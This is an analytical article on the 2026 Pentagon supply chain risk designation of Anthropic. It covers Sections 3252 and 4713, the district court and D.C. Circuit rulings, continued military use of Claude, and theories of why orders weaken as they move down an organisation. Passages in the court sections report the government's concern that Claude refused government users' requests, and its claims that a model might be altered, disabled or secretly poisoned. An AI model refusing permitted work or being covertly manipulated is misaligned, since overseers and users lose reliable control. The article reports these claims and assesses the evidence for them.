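# Why security agencies use AI systems that their own risk designations tell them to avoid

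## Risk designations and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A risk designation is a formal government finding that a supplier or product endangers security, which allows or requires agencies to exclude it. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued one against Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. Parts of the military kept using it, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. Whether this amounts to an implementation gap, a difference between what a policy orders and what the organisations under it do, depends on what the designation prohibited, who was allowed to delay compliance, and what the agencies stood to lose.

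### What a risk designation is

US law ties these designations to supply chain risk, which is the risk that an adversary sabotages or subverts a supplier's product to spy on, disrupt or degrade a government system. In 2010, Congress gave the Pentagon the power to act on that risk. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California traced the law to a worry that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. When Pentagon officials wrote the instructions for the law in 2012, they had in mind "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

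Two statutes matter in Anthropic's case. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of a 2018 act, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases. According to JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, the same act also lets the heads of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the national intelligence office act on recommendations from an interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council. A senior official from the White House budget office chairs the council, according to Mondaq, and its members include the Justice and Commerce departments as well as the security agencies.

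Officials have other ways to keep a product out, and most are less drastic. Before a system runs on a government network, a senior official must review the security evidence, accept the remaining risk in writing and grant an authorisation to operate. That decision covers one system in one setting, and a company that is refused can still fix the fault or sell elsewhere. Claude had done well in similar reviews under FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised it at the programme's highest levels for unclassified data.

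Debarment shuts a company out of new federal contracts across the government, usually for no more than three years, for fraud or comparable misconduct. The company has a right to notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 lacks debarment's standard procedures. The district court supposed that Congress left them out because it expected the section to be used to exclude foreign adversaries, who mostly have no such rights.

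An agency's mildest option is to decline to buy a product, which requires no finding against the supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court the Pentagon could have stopped at that if it was unhappy with Claude. A risk designation goes further because it also affects contractors who have built the product into what they sell to the military, and it puts on record that the government considers the supplier a danger.

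### How a model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon's components are the armed services, the regional and functional commands, and a number of agencies, including the NSA. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. It also belongs to the intelligence community, which the Director of National Intelligence oversees from outside the Pentagon, but its director answers to the Secretary of Defense. An order from the Secretary to all components therefore covers the NSA.

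Anthropic hands a finished Claude model to the Pentagon, a cloud provider, or a prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract and builds other firms' products into its own), rather than running Claude for the military from its own servers. Anthropic first entered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies through Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Since March 2025, the Pentagon has received Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, in this indirect way.

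Before a model goes into operational use, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The model does not change once it is deployed. According to evidence before the district court, which the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. Each new version counts as a new model and must be tested again.

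Anthropic could write limits into a contract, but it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. It could also train a model, before delivery, to refuse certain requests. Much of the later argument depended on the difference between contractual limits and trained refusals.

### The dispute up to 4 March 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it has supported the military since June 2024 and was the first company to put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, on classified government networks. The Pentagon's vetting agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year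 agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received contracts with the same maximum value, but until early 2026 Claude was the only model from the four companies authorised for classified settings.

Anthropic's usage policy, its contractual list of what customers may not do with a model, applied throughout. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed officials to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The district court found that Pentagon officials had not treated these limits as a security risk before the dispute.

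Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and decided that the terms were too restrictive, he said in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. That autumn the two sides were discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to Pentagon staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract language by email.

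Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth then made the demand general policy. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, a goal that would be hard to reconcile with a ban on one of the leading suppliers.

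The Pentagon's attitude hardened that month, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence software contractor, whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic described the inquiry as routine, but Michael took it as a threat to the Pentagon's access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports his alarm that a refusal by the software might leave troops exposed in "the next fight like this one". He went to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one provider with no alternative. The district court, discussing what appears to be the same inquiry, treated it as undisputed that Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

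Amodei met Secretary Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by late afternoon on 27 February. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Accounts of the threats varied. One person close to the talks told Michigan Public (2026) that the $200 million contract might be cancelled, while a Pentagon official spoke of compelling and blacklisting the company. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help move the military to another provider.

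In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, but that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

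Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, in letters dated 3 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letters covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. The Pentagon relied on both Section 3252 and Section 4713, and Hegseth asserted under Section 3252 that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, but it is consistent with the Pentagon still wanting Claude on its own terms.

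### The reasons each side gave

The Pentagon publicly presented the dispute as a matter of principle. In a statement carried by Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, it said that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes and that a vendor may not insert itself into the chain of command. Michael told Fortune (2026) more bluntly that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things".

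Michael also objected that case-by-case exceptions could not work in practice, because he could not foresee every use of AI over the next 20 years. When he asked Anthropic to imagine that the US had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to identify the target by eye, Anthropic offered an exception. When he raised a drone swarm, it offered another. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave him some support in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), saying that contractors do not usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products, since otherwise it would be "negotiating use cases for every contract".

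Michael set out the security argument in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's insistence on its terms, its statements to the press, its questions about a military operation, and a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that this last charge rested on Anthropic's offer to let the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic apparently meant the offer as flexibility, but Michael saw it as a veto.

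Anthropic gave a technical reason for its refusal on weapons and a rights-based reason for its refusal on surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and allowed that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve their reliability. On surveillance, he said that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this scattered data into a picture of any person's life "automatically and at massive scale". He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and that, as far as it knew, the two limits had not held back the military's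 use of its models.

The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Michael said that law and policy already barred both. If so, the two limits should have barely restricted it. But on surveillance, at least, the two sides disagreed about what the law allows and whether legal limits are enough. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people", which comes close to the lawful practice that Amodei wanted to keep Claude out of.

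The charge of possible sabotage has weaker support than the worry about refusals. The district court found nothing in the Pentagon's record to explain how Anthropic could access a model already deployed, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. The two courts also ruled in opposite ways on the label, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the designation under Section 4713 was still in effect in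 October.

### Keeping Claude and adopting Mythos

Soon after the designation, Gizmodo reported, the television journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Michael why the Pentagon was not removing Claude at once if the supply chain risk was genuine. Hegseth's announcement had offered no explanation, as Nextgov pointed out. American forces were by then using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping them identify targets quickly, and Michael himself described Anthropic as "deeply embedded" in the department. The President and the Secretary had both allowed six months for the change, so a command that kept using Claude in March was acting within its orders. But the orders themselves treated the same software both as a danger to military systems and as something those systems could not yet do without.

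Anthropic announced Mythos, by contrast, a month after the formal notice, on 7 April, and offered it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the district court, the NSA and NASA began deploying it, and the White House budget office began drawing up protocols for other agencies. By then a judge had suspended the Section 3252 designation, but the one under Section 4713 remained in force at the Pentagon. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

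The cost of replacing a familiar tool may explain why a command would keep using Claude. It cannot by itself explain the NSA's reported use of Mythos, a new model, because none of the agency's operations depended on it at the time of the designation.

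## What the designation legally forbids

By 4 March 2026 the government had restricted its dealings with Anthropic through a presidential directive, a social media post by Secretary Hegseth, and formal determinations under Sections 3252 and 4713. These four measures did not all bind the same people, and a federal court later blocked all of them except the Section 4713 determination. Whether someone who used Claude or Mythos broke a rule therefore depends on where they worked and when they used it.

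### Section 3252

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in the defence authorisation act for 2011, and it kept the power narrow. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. It applies only to national security systems, not to routine administrative systems such as payroll. The Secretary can exclude the supplier of a whole system, or the supplier of a component if tampering with that component could endanger the system. The Pentagon's regulations do not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted.

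Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials or other relevant officials. He must also find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must notify the relevant committees of Congress, explaining which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Pentagon regulations also require a joint recommendation from specified senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The section gives the supplier no right to advance notice of any of these steps. It guards against misuse by requiring officials to give their reasons to one another and to Congress.

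In Anthropic's case those reasons were thin. The Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer made the joint recommendation, but the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job of assessing supply chain risks from AI, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none discussed a milder measure, such as declining to buy Claude.

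Once in court, the government described the designation's legal effect as modest. The designation kept Anthropic out of procurements for national security systems, whether as a contractor or as a subcontractor. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said Pentagon contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. Under a general licence, they could even use it as a tool to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that use too, but not under this designation. Permitting it is awkward for the government's case, since a company intent on sabotage could presumably do harm through the code its model writes.

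### Section 4713

The head of any executive agency can use Section 4713, which covers more than national security systems. Its definition of supply chain risk resembles the older one but differs in a few words that became central to the litigation. It replaces "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It also adds the extraction of data, and it covers risks to information technology products and the information on them.

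Judge Gregory Katsas described the procedure in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency head must make the same two written findings as under Section 3252, on necessity and on less intrusive measures, and must specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take. These include refusing contracts with the supplier and barring subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

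Suppliers here have a right they lack under Section 3252: the agency head must give them notice and a chance to respond before making the determination. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may delay the notice, but must give it as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. Hegseth used this exception, and Anthropic learned of the determination on 4 March, the day after he made it. On 19 March the Pentagon sent a supplemental notice with its supporting materials. Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

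The actions Katsas listed concern contracts and subcontracts, and do not directly bar officers from using software already on the network. The Pentagon relied for that on an internal order from early March, in which its chief information officer gave components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A command that still had Claude installed in May was therefore within the deadline. A component that bought a new Anthropic product in May is harder to reconcile with the designation, because the statute lets the Pentagon block new purchases.

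Section 4713 also explains why Anthropic filed suit in two courts on 9 March. A supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act only in the D.C. Circuit, and only within 60 days. Anthropic brought its other claims in the district court in California.

### The President's directive and Hegseth's post

President Trump told every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology, but he cited no statute. The post was the only one of the four measures that applied to civilian agencies. Trump gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to stop, without listing them, and warned Anthropic of civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time.

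Hegseth's post reached furthest into contractors' private business. By its terms, a firm that sold boots to the Army could not use Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed this, and asked the judge to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but he never withdrew the post. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to the company in fear or confusion, and law firms advised defence contractors to rethink their ties with it. Trade associations told the district court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance". At least until the injunction, the post probably changed more behaviour outside government than either statute did, even though it had no legal authority.

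The 2018 act provides a lawful way to impose a government-wide ban. On a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an exclusion order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. If all three issue orders, the ban covers the whole government. The government did not rely on any such order against Anthropic in either lawsuit, and its broadest ban was based on the President's instruction.

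The table shows how the four measures applied to four kinds of user in early March 2026. The last column shows the legal position after the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September.

| User | President's directive | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | In force after 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon command | Stop use, within six months | Anthropic's service ends within six months | No purchases for national security systems | No contracts or subcontracts with Anthropic | Section 4713 |
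| NSA | As for the command | As for the command | As for the command; covers its intelligence systems | As for the command | Section 4713 |
| Civilian agency | Stop use at once | No bar | No bar | No bar, unless its own head makes a determination | No bar |
| Contractor's business unrelated to the military | No bar | No dealings with Anthropic | No bar | No bar | No bar |

Hegseth made the determination for the whole department, so it applies to the NSA just as it does to an Army command. When journalists reported in April that the NSA was deploying Mythos, Section 4713 was the measure that applied. By then, civilian agencies such as NASA, which the same reports mentioned, were under no bar.

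### The injunction and the refused stay

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. She stopped the agencies from carrying out the President's directive and suspended both Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and Lin expressly left it free to move to other providers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay, and the parties later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

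Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

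The injunction therefore freed civilian agencies to use Anthropic's models but did much less for the military. A court had suspended one supply chain risk designation, while another was still in force that spring. MeriTalk reported after the April order that the remaining designation still blocked contractors from using the models on defence contracts.

### The ruling of 27 August

Lin decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour. On Section 3252, Lin held that the definition covers covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had argued in his memorandum that the company's contract terms gave it "an operational veto" over the military and that this alone met the definition. Lin answered that asking awkward questions and being stubborn over contract terms do not make a supplier an adversary. If they did, Congress's limits on the Secretary's power would mean nothing.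 Axios expected an appeal when it reported the ruling in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards. The wrong official had assessed the risk, and no document showed that anyone had weighed a less restrictive measure. Michael had declared that the department considered such measures, but he named none. The government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not have covered Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin replied that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum, and that the ordinary rules already limit subcontracts with excluded firms.

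Two of Lin's holdings rest on the Constitution. She held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a hearing before the government barred it from federal work. She thought a hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could easily have corrected the memorandum's assumption that the company could interfere with models already in use. She also saw no emergency, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. Nine days earlier, in a case about the lidar maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon must notify a firm before labeling it a Chinese military company, unless the government can show a particular need for haste.

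Anthropic lost its claim that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, because it cited too little law to show that he had clearly exceeded his authority. Lin still barred the agencies from obeying the order because it was retaliatory and because Anthropic had no hearing. Several agencies had told her that dropping Claude was mere "internal IT housekeeping," but she did not accept this from the ones that had announced they were carrying out the President's order.

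### The ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit judges had differed at the hearing on 19 May. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg reported. Henderson found no evidence of malice and spoke of "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

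The D.C. Circuit judges split the same way in September. Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the Section 4713 designation, mainly on factual grounds. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had sometimes stopped government users from getting what they asked for, and a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority considered this ample support for finding a risk to national security.

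This reasoning works only if "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, and Katsas held that it does not. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes his opinion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He was willing to assume that the company's intentions were noble. He also addressed the evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, reasoning that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot be expected to keep a system "trapped in amber".

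The majority's requirement to consider less intrusive measures was much weaker than Lin's. Once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could break with Anthropic completely, without the department having to study every use of Claude by every prime contractor. The court treated any fault in the timing of the notice as harmless because Anthropic had since put its case to the Pentagon and lost. It also accepted that the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic only afterwards. A six-month phase-out seems at odds with that urgency, although there can be good reason to block new contracts at once and remove old software slowly.

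Katsas also rejected the free speech claim. He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential. This contradicts Lin's finding that the company's public criticism was a substantial motive. The two courts do not conflict on the statutes, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in Section 3252.

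Bot Mutiny quotes Henderson's dissent, in which she read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the list covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not mean to include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition. That looks like a mistake, since it contradicts her own words and would leave her little to dissent from on the statute.

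The wording favors the majority, because in 2018 Congress wrote the broader "any person" where the earlier law said "an adversary." Henderson's reading has the advantage that it limits the statute's reach. Most commercial software has limits that some customer would like removed, and the vendor usually built them in deliberately. If no motive is necessary, almost any such limit can count as a supply chain risk once an agency head objects to it. The finding about less intrusive measures is then the only safeguard against excluding a vendor over a disagreement, and the majority accepted that finding on rather general grounds.

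Critics have addressed both points. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words describe different threats. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling and stressed the uncertainty it creates for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

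On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request does not by itself suspend the designation. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small number for a forecast.

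### Whether the stated fear was real

Lin concluded that the Pentagon's security rationale appeared to be a pretext, partly because of the order of events. Hegseth announced the outcome on Friday 27 February, but Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday and the formal determination is dated that Tuesday. The only earlier document was a vendor's background report from 26 February, two days after Hegseth had threatened the designation, and it contained no evidence of the risks he later cited. The government replied that an official may prefer a result before the formal process is complete, citing a 2022 Supreme Court case. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider.

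The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. By the summer the government was telling the district court that the danger lay in a future version that Anthropic might secretly poison, and that real-time access was not its "true concern". It reported no sign of tampering from its audit of the Anthropic technology it already had.

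Lin also considered the government's conduct towards Anthropic inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company was a saboteur. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Michael sent a hopeful email about a new contract the day after the designation, and in April White House officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. The government offered no evidence to explain this conduct.

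The government drew the opposite inference from the continued talks. It argued that it would have broken off negotiations after Anthropic's public statements if it had wanted to punish speech. It also said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic publicly while negotiating privately, in talks that might well have succeeded, which would make the emails consistent with retaliation.

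The dealings are strong evidence against a fear of sabotage, because a sensible buyer would not sign a contract with a supplier it expected to sabotage its weapons software. They are only weak evidence against a fear of refusals, since a department worried that Claude would decline an order in wartime has good reason to seek a contract without restrictions, and even to threaten compulsion to get one. The September majority relied mainly on the risk of refusals, whereas Lin was testing a claim of sabotage, because Section 3252 requires one.

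The government also argues that trust in a model's maker is a legitimate security question, on which judges should defer to it. Engineers can inspect ordinary software line by line, at least in principle, but the Pentagon evaluates a model mostly by testing it, and no set of test prompts covers every situation. This argument is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of a frontier model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. Unlike the other suppliers, Anthropic had questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public. Open objection is poor evidence of a plan to deceive, because a company that meant to tamper with its models would do better to accept the Pentagon's terms.

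The government's two defences are also hard to reconcile. In Washington it won on the ground that Anthropic had refused a contract term. In California it said it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin inferred from this that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. Lin found nothing in the record to show that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic before the dispute became public, though the refusal may have been what first caused that distrust.

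This limits what one can conclude from the continued use of Claude. If Lin is right about the facts, the designation never identified a danger of sabotage, and a unit that kept using the model was not taking a risk that a working safety control would have prevented. If the September majority is right, the danger was that Claude might refuse a task at a bad moment, and a unit could reduce that risk by testing the model on its own work and keeping a substitute ready. In either case, nobody established that Claude was likely to betray its users. Section 4713 still bound the Pentagon, however, and a component that disregarded it without permission would have been disobeying a lawful order, even if it was right about the software.

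## How an order weakens between the top of an organisation and its users

A lawful order can also weaken without anyone defying it. Information officers, contracting officers, network administrators, prime contractors and local commanders stood between Hegseth's determination and the analysts using Claude, and many of them had to act before Claude was removed from a given machine. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) points out that a policy only sets out what should happen, and that a problem goes away only when people behave differently.

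Since the early 1970s, political scientists and sociologists have studied why orders weaken on their way down an organisation, mostly in job programmes, schools and welfare offices. Some blame the number of people who must agree before an order is carried out. Others look at the staff who apply rules under pressure, or at leaders who may need to have a rule more than they need it to work.

Delay alone does not mean that an order has failed. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early attempt at a general model, defines implementation as beginning once a legislature or a court has settled the goals, and repeats an older warning that "you can't finish what you haven't started." Similarly, the Pentagon's components had 180 days to remove Claude, so not having removed it could not count as an implementation gap before early September.

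### Chains of agreement

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), the usual starting point for research on policy implementation, follows a federal job programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration committed about $23 million to public works and business loans there, hoping to create jobs for unemployed residents, many of them Black. Several years later the programme had built little and created few jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky found that almost everyone supported the aim, but that officials had to reach about 70 separate agreements on matters such as designs, loan terms and hiring plans.

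A programme that depends on many agreements can be almost certain to fail even when people at every step are well disposed to it. If each agreement succeeds with probability *a*, independently of the others, then all *n* succeed with probability *a* to the power *n*. With 70 agreements, the chance that all succeed is about one in six million if each has an 80% chance, under 3% if each has a 95% chance, and 49% if each has a 99% chance.

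Governments do finish programmes, so this argument is too pessimistic. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) recounts that Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 with a more hopeful version, which relaxed the assumption that the agreements are independent. Bowen also pointed out that officials who hear "no" can ask again. Suppose each of the 70 agreements has an 80% chance on every attempt, and the programme's backers may try three times. Each agreement then has a 99.2% chance of success, and the whole chain has a 57% chance. Backers can also bundle clearances. If there are seven packages, each with an 80% chance and only one attempt, all seven succeed 21% of the time. Backers can also build a bandwagon, so that early agreements make later ones more likely, or drop the parts of the programme that attract the most objections.

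Alexander went further and concluded that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions and that its probabilities have no empirical basis. Nobody had measured how often officials in Oakland said yes. The calculation is useful for seeing how small frictions accumulate, but not for forecasting.

The evidence behind the pessimism is also limited. Sabatier (1986), in *Top down and Bottom up Approaches to Implementation*, observed that most of the early American studies, including the one on Oakland, analysed a single case. Later researchers compared programmes and tried to explain why some did better than others. Sabatier also thought that the usual study period of four to six years was too short to show what a programme achieves. By that standard, it is very early to judge a nine-month-old ban.

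### The same arithmetic applied to a ban

In Oakland one refusal could hold up a building, but a ban can partly succeed. If 39 components remove a model and one keeps it, the 39 removals still stand. Requiring every component to comply is therefore a much harsher test than requiring nearly all of them to, and the gap between the results of the two tests widens quickly as the number of components grows.

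If an organisation has 40 components and each has a 0.95 probability of complying with an order, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 comply is 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13%. An observer looking for a violation will therefore find at least one about 87% of the time, even though 38 of the 40 components comply on average.

One violation is therefore weak evidence about the average rate of compliance. Suppose a lax organisation also has 40 components, but each complies with probability 0.7. At least one of them is practically certain to violate the order. An observer who first thought the strict and lax descriptions equally likely, and then learned that some component had kept the software, should raise the probability of the lax one only from 50% to 53%. Learning that a randomly chosen component had kept it would raise the probability to 86%, because such a component is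 six times as likely to violate the order in the lax organisation.

The news reports of continued military use in the spring of 2026 are good evidence that some components kept using Claude, but weak evidence of how many did. Journalists and leakers are more likely to report a command that uses a blacklisted model in a war than one that quietly uninstalls it.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption for software. If all 40 components reach a model through one cloud platform, the platform's administrator decides for all of them. If the administrator complies with probability 0.95, the chance of full compliance is 95% instead of 13%, although the average compliance rate is the same. The other 5% of the time, all 40 components violate the order. Real networks probably fall in between, with some shared platforms and some local copies.

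How much a single exception matters depends on the type of risk. If the concern is sabotage or spying, one compromised system on a shared network can expose the rest, so 95% compliance may add little safety. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on a different concern, that Claude might refuse a task at a bad moment. A refusal mostly hurts the unit that asked, so each unit that removes Claude reduces the total risk by roughly its own share.

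The need for several people to agree hinders new purchases much more than the continued use of installed software. A component can keep software it already has without new approval from anyone. To buy a new product from a designated supplier, it needs the agreement of a contracting officer, a lawyer, a security assessor and the official who signs the authorisation to operate, all of whom have presumably heard of the ban. If each would agree half the time, independently, all four would agree about 6% of the time. Adoption against an order should therefore be rare. Where it happens, the most likely explanation is that somebody senior wanted the product, so the four decisions were not independent.

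### Discretion at the bottom

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) examines frontline workers, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who spend much of their day out of their supervisors' sight. They have too many cases, too little time and instructions that never quite fit the person in front of them, so they invent routines and shortcuts. A welfare office may consistently favour some clients over others, even though its regulations forbid this, because the regulations compete with constant pressures on staff. Lipsky argued that these decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this view, a stricter memorandum from headquarters changes little because it does not reduce the workload.

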